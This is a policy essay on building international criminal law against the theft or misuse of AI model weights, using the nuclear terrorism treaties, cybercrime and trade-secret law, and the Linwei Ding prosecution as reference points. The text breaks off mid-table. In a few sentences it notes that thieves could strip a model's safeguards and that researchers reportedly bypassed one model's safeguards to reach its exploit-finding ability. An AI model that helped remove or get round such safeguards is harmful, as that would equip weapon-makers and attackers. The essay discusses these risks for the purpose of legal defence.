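# Nuclear terrorism treaties as models for making the theft or misuse of AI model weights an international crime

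## How the nuclear treaties work, and why AI weights are compared with nuclear material

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005 (the Nuclear Terrorism Convention), and the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material of 1980, which its parties widened by an amendment in 2005 (the amended Physical Protection Convention), deal with nuclear theft and nuclear terrorism by individuals. Both treaties require governments to make certain acts crimes under their own laws and to help one another bring offenders to trial.

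Some security writers now compare the most capable AI models to nuclear material, as something terrorists or hostile states might steal and use for mass killing. A thief would want the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines what the model does. A treaty modeled on the nuclear ones might make it a crime everywhere to steal that file or use it to build a weapon. No published treaty draft appears to attempt this.

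### From treaty text to national courtroom

Lawyers call treaties of this type suppression conventions. A United Nations collection of terrorism treaties includes both nuclear treaties, along with the conventions on terrorist bombings (1997) and the financing of terrorism (1999).

A suppression convention works in linked steps, as the Nuclear Terrorism Convention shows (reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2014). Article 2 defines the forbidden acts. Under Article 5, each state party (a state that has accepted the treaty as binding, by ratification or accession) must make those acts crimes in its national law, with penalties that reflect their gravity. Article 9 requires each party to establish jurisdiction (the power of its courts to hear a case) over offences committed on its territory, on its ships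 and aircraft, or by its nationals anywhere. A party may also establish jurisdiction in other cases, such as when the victim is one of its nationals.

Finally, when a suspect is in the territory of a state party, that state must investigate the allegation and, where the circumstances warrant it, make sure the person remains available for extradition or prosecution. It must then either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the act took place. This duty to extradite or prosecute would leave suspects no safe haven if every state accepted it.

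A state that does not extradite a suspect only has to submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide whether to proceed as they would for any other grave offence. They may drop a weak case, and a court may acquit. Other articles make the offences extraditable under existing extradition treaties between the parties and require the parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" with investigations and evidence.

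Only national courts try offenders under these treaties. In both treaties, the International Court of Justice only settles disputes between states about what the treaty means, and a state may opt out of this when it joins. "International crime" is therefore a loose term for these offences, which are national crimes that many states have promised to define in the same way. If a state joins a treaty but never passes the necessary statute, its prosecutors may have no offence to charge.

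The Nuclear Terrorism Convention is also mainly limited to cases that cross borders. Most of it does not apply if the act takes place in one state, the suspect and victims are nationals of that state, the suspect is found there, and no other state has a claim to jurisdiction.

### What each nuclear treaty covers

The Physical Protection Convention came first and dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport. Its parties adopted the Amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). The Amendment extended protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also added more forms of trafficking and sabotage to the list of crimes. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025)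 describes the convention and its Amendment as the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and facilities.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention grew out of the United Nations' work on terrorism. The General Assembly set up a drafting committee in December 1996. The committee finished the text at a session ending on 1 April 2005, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 13 April (United Nations, *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2005). The convention has been in force since 2007.

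The two treaties overlap, but the amended Physical Protection Convention focuses on securing nuclear material, while the Nuclear Terrorism Convention focuses on what someone intends to do with radioactive material. The consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) lists the first treaty's purposes as protecting civilian nuclear material and facilities worldwide, combating offences against them, and helping states cooperate on both. Each party must run its own protection regime and punish theft. The treaty excludes material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers radioactive material in general, including sources too weak for a bomb but dangerous if scattered, and its definition is not limited to civilian material.

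The two conventions require a prosecutor to prove different things. Suppose a technician steals plutonium to sell and does not care what the buyer does with it. Under the amended Physical Protection Convention, the theft is itself an offence, and the prosecutor need not show that the technician wished to harm anyone. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not make theft alone an offence. It covers people who possess radioactive material, or make or possess a device, with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage, and they can be prosecuted before any attack takes place. It also covers anyone who helps a group while knowing what the group intends.

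This suggests that the two conventions could serve as models for different AI offences. The amended Physical Protection Convention is the closer model for an offence of stealing weights, because the theft is wrong whatever the motive. An offence of using AI to build a weapon is closer to those in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, because the tool is often lawful and the purpose makes its use a crime.

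### What weights are and what a thief gains

The weights of an AI model are its numerical parameters, usually billions of them, which the developer's computers adjust during training. CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that a company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own or rented machines and lets customers send requests to the model, whereas anyone may download open weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them.

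The file is large by household standards and small by those of a data centre. Take a model with one trillion parameters, and suppose that each parameter occupies one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves the file in about 2.2 hours. A line ten times as fast takes a little over 13 minutes. If the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, both times double.

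Stealing an AI model's weights can save a thief most of the cost of training the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the United States government would handle AI threats, quotes Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who explain that the weights are the product of the computing power, prepared data and improved methods that went into training. In some cases, whoever acquires them can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what training cost. Theft alone isn't always enough, because running the model requires suitable chips with enough memory to hold the weights.

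For a group that wants a weapon, avoiding supervision probably matters more than the savings. CBS News reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because the model runs on a closed system that the company oversees. A group running its own copy would not have that oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards and make the model more capable in harmful fields.

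Commercial gain is less certain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that even a state could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it would lack the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee makes an exception for a cost-effective model that was not yet on the market. The argument also does not apply to buyers who want the model for private use, as a terrorist group would.

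### The record of weight thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Their statement does not cover leaks. No confirmed theft appears to have become public between then and early October 2026.

That is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one who does has commercial reasons to stay quiet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Of the priorities they scored, they gave the highest importance to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for companies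 that sell AI security services, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could enlarge that market, though the examples they list don't include the deterrence strategy.

A lack of recorded cases would not in itself rule out a treaty, because states can agree on a crime in advance. The preamble of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention refers to what acts of nuclear terrorism "may" cause, and to existing treaties that did not deal with them adequately. Without real cases, however, states lack evidence about who steals, how, and where existing law fails.

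### Whether weights resemble fissile material

A nuclear explosive requires fissile material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium. The best-known attempt to apply nuclear policy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares AI chips, not model weights, to uranium.

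Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, with licences, records of each transfer and on-site inspections. One reason is that chips are physical objects that are hard to make, come from few manufacturers, and are things officials can count, track and inspect. Another is that the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

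They put weights under a different heading, information security, alongside the design details of nuclear weapons and laboratory protocols for biological ones. They write that such information is "irreversibly proliferated" once published, and say the same of weights that could help to make weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that a public release of such weights may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because it could also give terrorists access. Their remedies include international agreements to stop the spread of high-risk models, but they do not work out a criminal treaty.

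The offences in the two nuclear treaties concern material, devices and facilities, and neither treaty makes it an offence to steal a bomb design. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention comes closest, by requiring states to prohibit the illegal activities of people who knowingly give technical assistance or information for its offences. If weights are secret information, a drafter can borrow the treaties' legal mechanisms but not their definitions of what is protected.

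The comparison with nuclear material still has some merit, because stolen weights are in one respect closer to stolen plutonium than to a stolen bomb design. Someone who steals a bomb design has yet to obtain the uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb. Someone who steals weights already has the result of the hardest work. The thief doesn't need to understand how the developer trained the model, only how to run it, and may be able to rent the chips. This similarity is the best reason for starting from a treaty on theft.

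Weights, unlike nuclear material, can be copied, and this limits the comparison. A careful inventory reveals that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the laboratory's file intact. Police can seize stolen plutonium because it is in only one place, and the amended Physical Protection Convention provides for the return of what they recover. Returning a copied file achieves nothing if another copy survives. A thief can also send weights abroad electronically, while a smuggler has to carry plutonium past border guards and radiation detectors.

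Nuclear law has no counterpart to open weights either. Developers publish the weights of some very capable models, and CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit the practice. A treaty on weights would have to protect some files as dangerous secrets while similar files were publicly available.

### A hypothetical case

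These points are easier to test on a hypothetical case. An engineer who is a national of State A works at an AI laboratory in State B. The engineer copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of the day, from the laboratory to a rented server in State C. The file is 1 terabyte, so the transfer takes a little more than two hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. The engineer then flies home to State A and sells a copy to a group in State D that wants to make a biological weapon. The case leaves open how much the engineer knows about the group's plan, because guilt may depend on it.

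At least three copies now exist: the laboratory's, the one on the server and the group's. Because the laboratory still has its copy, an inventory would show nothing missing.

If the engineer had stolen plutonium from a civilian store in State B, and all four states were parties to the amended Physical Protection Convention, the Convention would apply. State B would have jurisdiction because the theft happened there, and State A because the engineer is its national. State A, where the engineer now lives, would have to extradite the engineer or put the case before its own prosecutors. State C and State D would have to help with evidence. None of these duties applies to the theft of a weight file, because a file is not nuclear material. State B has to find some other law that the engineer has broken, and State A may not have a similar one.

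## What existing law already punishes when weights are stolen

Two kinds of criminal law could apply to the engineer in the hypothetical case. Computer-crime law punishes breaking into systems, and trade-secret law punishes taking valuable confidential information. If these laws already deal adequately with the theft of weights, a new treaty would add little.

Several governments want to check what existing law covers before anyone creates new international offences for AI. UN members are discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and a Russian one that covers the criminal use of AI. Neither proposal, as the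 paper describes it, mentions weights. The United Kingdom has asked states to assess first whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international frameworks leave a genuine gap, a test that also suits a treaty on weights.

### The two cybercrime treaties

The older treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe drafted it, but other states may join, and the United States is a party. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Another 13 states, including South Korea and Mexico, had been invited to join. China and Russia are not parties.

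China and Russia have both signed the UN cybercrime convention, but it is not yet in force. According to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state joins and closes for signature on 31 December 2026. States that miss that date can still accede. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries had signed and three had ratified by early December 2026. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam are the three that have ratified, and 37 more states must join to reach forty.

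The United States has not signed the convention. When it opened for signature in October 2025, a State Department spokesperson said only that the country "continues to review the treaty", according to The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries*.

Both treaties require their parties to punish a similar set of offences. The table applies four of these offences to an outside hacker who steals weights and to the engineer.

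| Offence | Budapest Convention | UN convention | Outside hacker | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access to a computer system | Article 2 | Article 7 | Yes | Only if the engineer had no right to open that part of the system |
| Illegal interception of private data transmissions | Article 3 | Article 8 | Yes, if the hacker captures the file in transit | No, because the engineer sends the file and does not intercept it |
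| Damaging, deleting or altering data | Article 4 | Article 9 | Not for copying alone | Not for copying alone, but possibly for deleting access logs |
| Misuse of devices, such as hacking tools and passwords | Article 6 | Article 11 | Yes, if the hacker obtains a tool or password for the break-in | No, if the engineer uses an ordinary staff login |

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention punishes access "without right", which clearly covers an outside hacker but is harder to apply to an engineer at the laboratory. The laboratory hired the engineer to work on the model and may have provided a login that opens the weight file. Copying the file to a private server breaks the employment contract, but the engineer had permission to open the file.

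National courts decide how far such permission extends. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal computer-crime statute, because his job entitled him to use the database, whatever his reason. On that reading, an insider commits the offence only by accessing files, folders or databases that are off limits. A laboratory can therefore affect whether a theft counts as computer crime by how it sets access rights. If only a few staff may open the weights, anyone else who opens them acts without right.

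The treaties also let states narrow the offence. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish illegal access only where the offender infringes security measures with intent to obtain data or other dishonest or criminal intent, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). An engineer who logs in normally may not have infringed any security measure.

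Article 13 of the UN convention covers theft and fraud by computer, but it does not help much either. It requires the offender to cause someone a loss of property, and a laboratory whose weights have been copied still has them.

Neither treaty makes it an offence simply to hold or sell stolen data. The UN convention does require states to punish the laundering of criminal proceeds, which can include intangible property. A buyer who knew that a hacker had stolen the weights might be guilty of laundering. But if the engineer's access was lawful, there may be no earlier offence under the convention, so the file may not count as criminal proceeds.

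### Trade-secret crime

Trade-secret law fits the engineer's case better because it covers what a person does with information, not only how they got access to it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. The weights of a closed model should qualify if the laboratory takes such steps, but published weights cannot.

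The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two crimes. Section 1832, on theft of trade secrets, carries up to 10 years for each count. The prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries up to 15 years and requires proof that the accused knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

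Both sections cover copying, so they apply even if the original remains in place. They also cover anyone who receives or buys a trade secret knowing it was stolen. The Act can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States.

Other countries' laws vary, and treaties have done little to align them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect confidential business information, but not to make taking it a crime. Two regional trade agreements do require members to make it a crime.

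Article 18.78 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom, requires criminal penalties for at least one of these acts:

- unauthorised and wilful access to a trade secret held in a computer system
- unauthorised and wilful misappropriation of a trade secret
- fraudulent disclosure, or unauthorised and wilful disclosure, of a trade secret.

A member that chooses only the first may still have no crime to charge an insider with. Members may also limit the penalties to certain cases, such as acts for financial gain or acts that harm national security.

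The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is stricter on this point. Article 20.71 requires all three to punish wilful misappropriation, so none of them can punish only unauthorised access. They may still limit the crime to acts that are for commercial gain, related to a product or service in commerce, or intended to injure the owner, a list that does not include national security.

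### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The closest real case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages about the chips, networking hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. He did not take weights, but like the hypothetical engineer, he was an insider who moved his employer's files to an outside account and had business plans abroad.

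Ding uploaded the material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The Hacker News reports that he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The scheme failed in late 2023, when Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in China.

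Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, but not with illegal access to a computer.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Many of the 105 documents at issue were open to more than 160,000 employees, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury rejected the argument and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

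On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts, because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge had ruled earlier that the espionage section does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, according to Courthouse News, so prosecutors had to prove only what Ding knew or intended.

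Timing was part of the problem. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but Ding had uploaded the files months before. Any offence that depends on the thief's purpose at the moment of copying would be hard to prove for the same reason against someone who copies weights first and looks for a buyer later.

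The theft convictions stood. In June Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. It argued that the proper range was zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria's sentence was above that range. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal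 Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

The sentence is not unusually light for this crime. Anthony Levandowski, who took confidential material from Google's self-driving car programme, received 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. A Broadcom engineer who consulted stolen trade secrets while working for a Chinese start-up received eight months, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

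The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts in the Ding case, according to the Associated Press in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The case that existing law is enough

There is a good argument that states do not need a new treaty. A hacker who breaks into a laboratory to steal weights commits a type of offence that all 82 parties to the Budapest Convention have agreed to punish. An insider who steals them in the United States faces up to 10 years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft. The jury convicted Ding even though a large number of employees could read many of the documents, and the case would be easier to make if a laboratory let only a few people copy its weights.

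The existing offences also do not depend on a particular technology. Anjum and Abdalla note that the UN convention can apply to conduct that involves new technologies, and that using AI does not automatically turn an act into a new category of crime. The group in State D would probably break weapons and terrorism laws as soon as it began its work, whether or not it used the model.

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so there is no known case of a thief escaping punishment because the law lacked a suitable offence. States could also address many of the weaknesses in existing law by simpler means than a new treaty, such as joining the Budapest Convention or passing trade-secret statutes that cover insiders. A government that has done neither may be unlikely to ratify a more demanding treaty.

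This argument is strongest when the thief, the laboratory and the evidence are all in one country with modern laws. It is much weaker in the hypothetical case, where the engineer has left and someone else has a copy of the weights.

### What existing law leaves out

The engineer is now in State A. If State A does not punish trade-secret theft by insiders, its prosecutors may have no crime to charge. State B may also be unable to obtain extradition, which usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries. US authorities could try Ding because they arrested him in the United States. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a thief who had already returned there might never have been tried.

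The cybercrime treaties contain a limited duty to extradite or prosecute. Under Article 24 of the Budapest Convention, a state that refuses extradition because the suspect is its national, or because it claims jurisdiction, must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. The UN convention has a similar rule for nationals. These duties cover only the offences in each treaty, so they may not apply to an engineer who had permission to open the weight file. The trade agreements that require states to criminalise trade-secret theft contain no such duty. This gap is probably the best argument for a new treaty, because the amended Physical Protection Convention imposes the duty whether the thief was an intruder or a trusted employee.

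Later recipients are also hard to prosecute. The US Act covers a buyer who knows that the weights are stolen, but a prosecutor must also prove either intended economic benefit and harm to the owner, or a link to a foreign government. Intended economic benefit is hard to prove if a group wants the weights for a weapon and has no commercial plans, or if someone passes on a copy for ideological reasons. If a thief posts the weights online, they may soon cease to be secret, so trade-secret law might not cover people who download them afterwards.

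The United States has used sanctions against companies linked to Ding. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without prior communication, according to The Straits Times article *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can freeze assets and restrict banking, and a government can impose them without catching anyone. But they do not put a suspect on trial or recover a file, and a terrorist group may have no US assets to freeze.

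Under trade-secret law, the thief's guilt also depends on the victim's precautions. If a laboratory's security was careless, prosecutors might be unable to prove that its weights were a trade secret, even though careless security makes theft more likely and the stolen model is just as dangerous. Under the amended Physical Protection Convention, by contrast, stealing plutonium is an offence however badly the operator guarded it.

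Penalties follow commercial value as well. US sentencing guidelines for theft rely heavily on the victim's loss, which is why Ding's lawyers could argue for a range that started at zero. Relying on loss would not always favour a weight thief, because the guidelines allow a court to estimate it from what the stolen information cost to develop, which could be an enormous sum for a frontier model. But a cheaper model trained on biological data may be very useful to someone making a weapon, and a judge who measures only the laboratory's loss has no reason to punish its theft more severely than the theft of an expensive but harmless model.

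## Defining which weights a treaty would protect

A treaty on AI weights would protect a file because it is dangerous in the wrong hands rather than because it is valuable to its owner, so the drafters would have to define which weights are dangerous enough to cover. A court in State A would then have to apply that definition to the engineer's 1-terabyte file. The nuclear treaties define the material they cover by its physical properties, but no equally simple test exists for weights.

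### How the nuclear treaties define their material

The Physical Protection Convention, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2026), defines nuclear material by its isotopes, the forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass. It covers plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and natural uranium that is no longer ore or ore residue. It also covers anything that contains one of these, so plutonium mixed with another substance still counts. The only plutonium it excludes is more than 80% plutonium-238, which is useful as a heat source but not for bombs.

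The definition does not depend on how well the material would work in a weapon. Plutonium recycled through reactor fuel can contain about 30% or more plutonium-240, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*. This high plutonium-240 content makes it harder to use in a bomb than weapons-grade plutonium, but stealing either is the same offence.

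Annex II of the convention then sorts the material by mass. These are the figures for material that has not been in a reactor, from the copy that the Federation of American Scientists published as *Levels of Physical Protection to Be Applied in International Transport* (1980):

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
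| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The categories determine how strictly a state must guard the material, but the theft offence has no minimum mass. Stealing ten grams of plutonium is an offence, although that amount is too small even for Category III.

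A prosecutor therefore has to prove only what the substance is. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a sample and weigh the rest of the material, and the defence can ask another laboratory to repeat the measurements. The results do not depend on the owner's records or the owner's view of the material's value.

The masses listed in Annex II have also stayed the same over time. The 2005 Amendment changed two footnotes to the annex to add a modern unit of radiation dose, but it did not change the masses. Current US regulations use the same masses, in the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*.

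The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has a looser definition. Its definition of radioactive material includes other radioactive substances that may cause death, serious injury or substantial damage because of their radiological or fissile properties (Centre for International Law, *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2005). A court may have to judge whether a particular source is dangerous enough. This uncertainty does little harm because the possession offence requires harmful intent, which a hospital that owns a radiation source does not have. A theft offence that does not require harmful intent needs a more exact definition.

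### Why weights have no equivalent test

An expert who opens a weight file can count the parameters and usually work out the model's structure, but neither shows how much computation went into training. For the standard kind of language model, engineers estimate that total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, and the formula counts every token that the model processes in training. Take two models with a trillion parameters each, one trained on 20 trillion tokens and the other on 10 trillion:

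6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

6 × 10^12 × 1 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations

At one byte per parameter, both files take up 1 terabyte. If the law set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, it would protect one file and not the other, and a court would need the training records to tell which one was protected. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the first model used a tenth of them, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

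### Four ways to draw the line

**Training compute.** A treaty could protect any weights that took more than a set number of operations to train. Some laws already use such thresholds to decide which developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26. Such thresholds work reasonably well for regulation because developers have the records they need to calculate the total.

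In a theft trial, a prosecutor in State A would have to obtain the developer's training logs from State B and persuade the court that the developer, who is also the victim, had calculated the training compute correctly. The defence could not check that figure by examining the weights file. A compute threshold may also exclude the weights that matter most, since a small model trained on biological data could fall far below it.

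A treaty could instead define protected weights by measured capability, covering those that give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. This definition is closest to the treaty's purpose, but it is hard to prove that a model meets it. The prosecutor would need experts to run the model on dangerous tasks and show that it helps people do what they could not otherwise do. Two teams can get different results from the same weights if they use different instructions or tools, or if one is better at getting around the model's refusals. A fair trial would also require letting the defence see the tests, some of which could help a weapon-maker.

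A capability can also come to light long after training, making a model look more dangerous without any change to its weights. In June 2026 a US company warned officials that researchers had bypassed an Anthropic model's safeguards and gained access to its full ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

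The treaty could designate a body to keep an official list of protected models. The prosecutor would then have to show that the model was on the list on the day of the theft and that the stolen file came from that model. Judges would not have to decide how dangerous the model was. International drug treaties work similarly. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on which substances to add to the treaties' schedules, and the parties then control those substances under national law.

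The United States has already controlled models by name. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

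The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a named model, but also that it can be unclear what naming a model covers. Mayer Brown points out that the letter covered remote access as well as the models themselves, although the department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. A treaty body would face similar disputes, and its members might also disagree about whose models to list.

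A list could also omit a laboratory's most valuable model, which the laboratory may not have announced, and a thief could take it before the body lists it. Listing it early would tell thieves what to look for. A secret list would avoid that, but people need to be able to find out what the criminal law forbids.

**The owner's marking.** The simplest test would protect any weights their owner had marked secret. The prosecutor would need to prove only that the file was marked and that the accused took it. But a company could mark every model it owned, including harmless ones, and so decide which thefts were international crimes. A careless company could leave a dangerous model unmarked, and the defence could then argue as Ding's lawyers did at his trial. Marking is useful evidence that an insider knew the file was off limits, but it does not show whether the weights are dangerous, so it should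 not be the only test.

An official list is probably the best of these definitions for a criminal court, because it leaves the least for experts to dispute. Compute and capability would be more useful earlier, when the body decides which weights to list.

### The American definition of January 2025

One government has legally defined which weights need protection, though for export licensing rather than criminal law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 on the US list of controlled exports. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The preamble also gives the threshold as 10^26 "or more", a discrepancy that would matter in a criminal statute. The operation count includes later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data.

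The bureau described compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Officials expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The entry did not apply to:

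- weights that their developer had published
- published weights that someone had trained further, if the extra training stayed within a limit
- closed models less powerful than the best published model.

The limit on extra training was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. The percentage would set the limit once training such a model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations.

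The exemption for weaker closed models had a sensible purpose, since people have little reason to steal a model when anyone can download a better one. But the rule's note compared models by training operations instead of capabilities. Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a better open model later appeared whose performance could be matched with only 5 × 10^25. Read literally, the note would not exempt the older model, because its training used more operations than it would now take to match the open model.

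The rule let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other listed places, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, receive covered weights without a licence if they met security conditions. It placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model remotely. It did cover weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls, even after the weights were fine-tuned or compressed.

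Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. But GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal or replace the rule, so it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also reported in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) that the rule had not been formally rescinded.

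It appears to have no general successor. The letter to Anthropic controlled particular models and gave no technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a threshold once it has worked out which features of a model concern it.

4E091 is therefore a useful but untested draft. Even if the department had enforced it, exporters would have classified their own models or asked the government to do so. No prosecutor had to prove to a jury how many operations were used to train a model.

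### How quickly a definition would go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations will take a third as many after one year and a twenty-seventh after three:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

A new model could then be as dangerous as those the treaty was meant to cover, yet need less than 4% of the computation set as the threshold for protection.

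Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months for models from 2012 to 2023, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

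| Estimate | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
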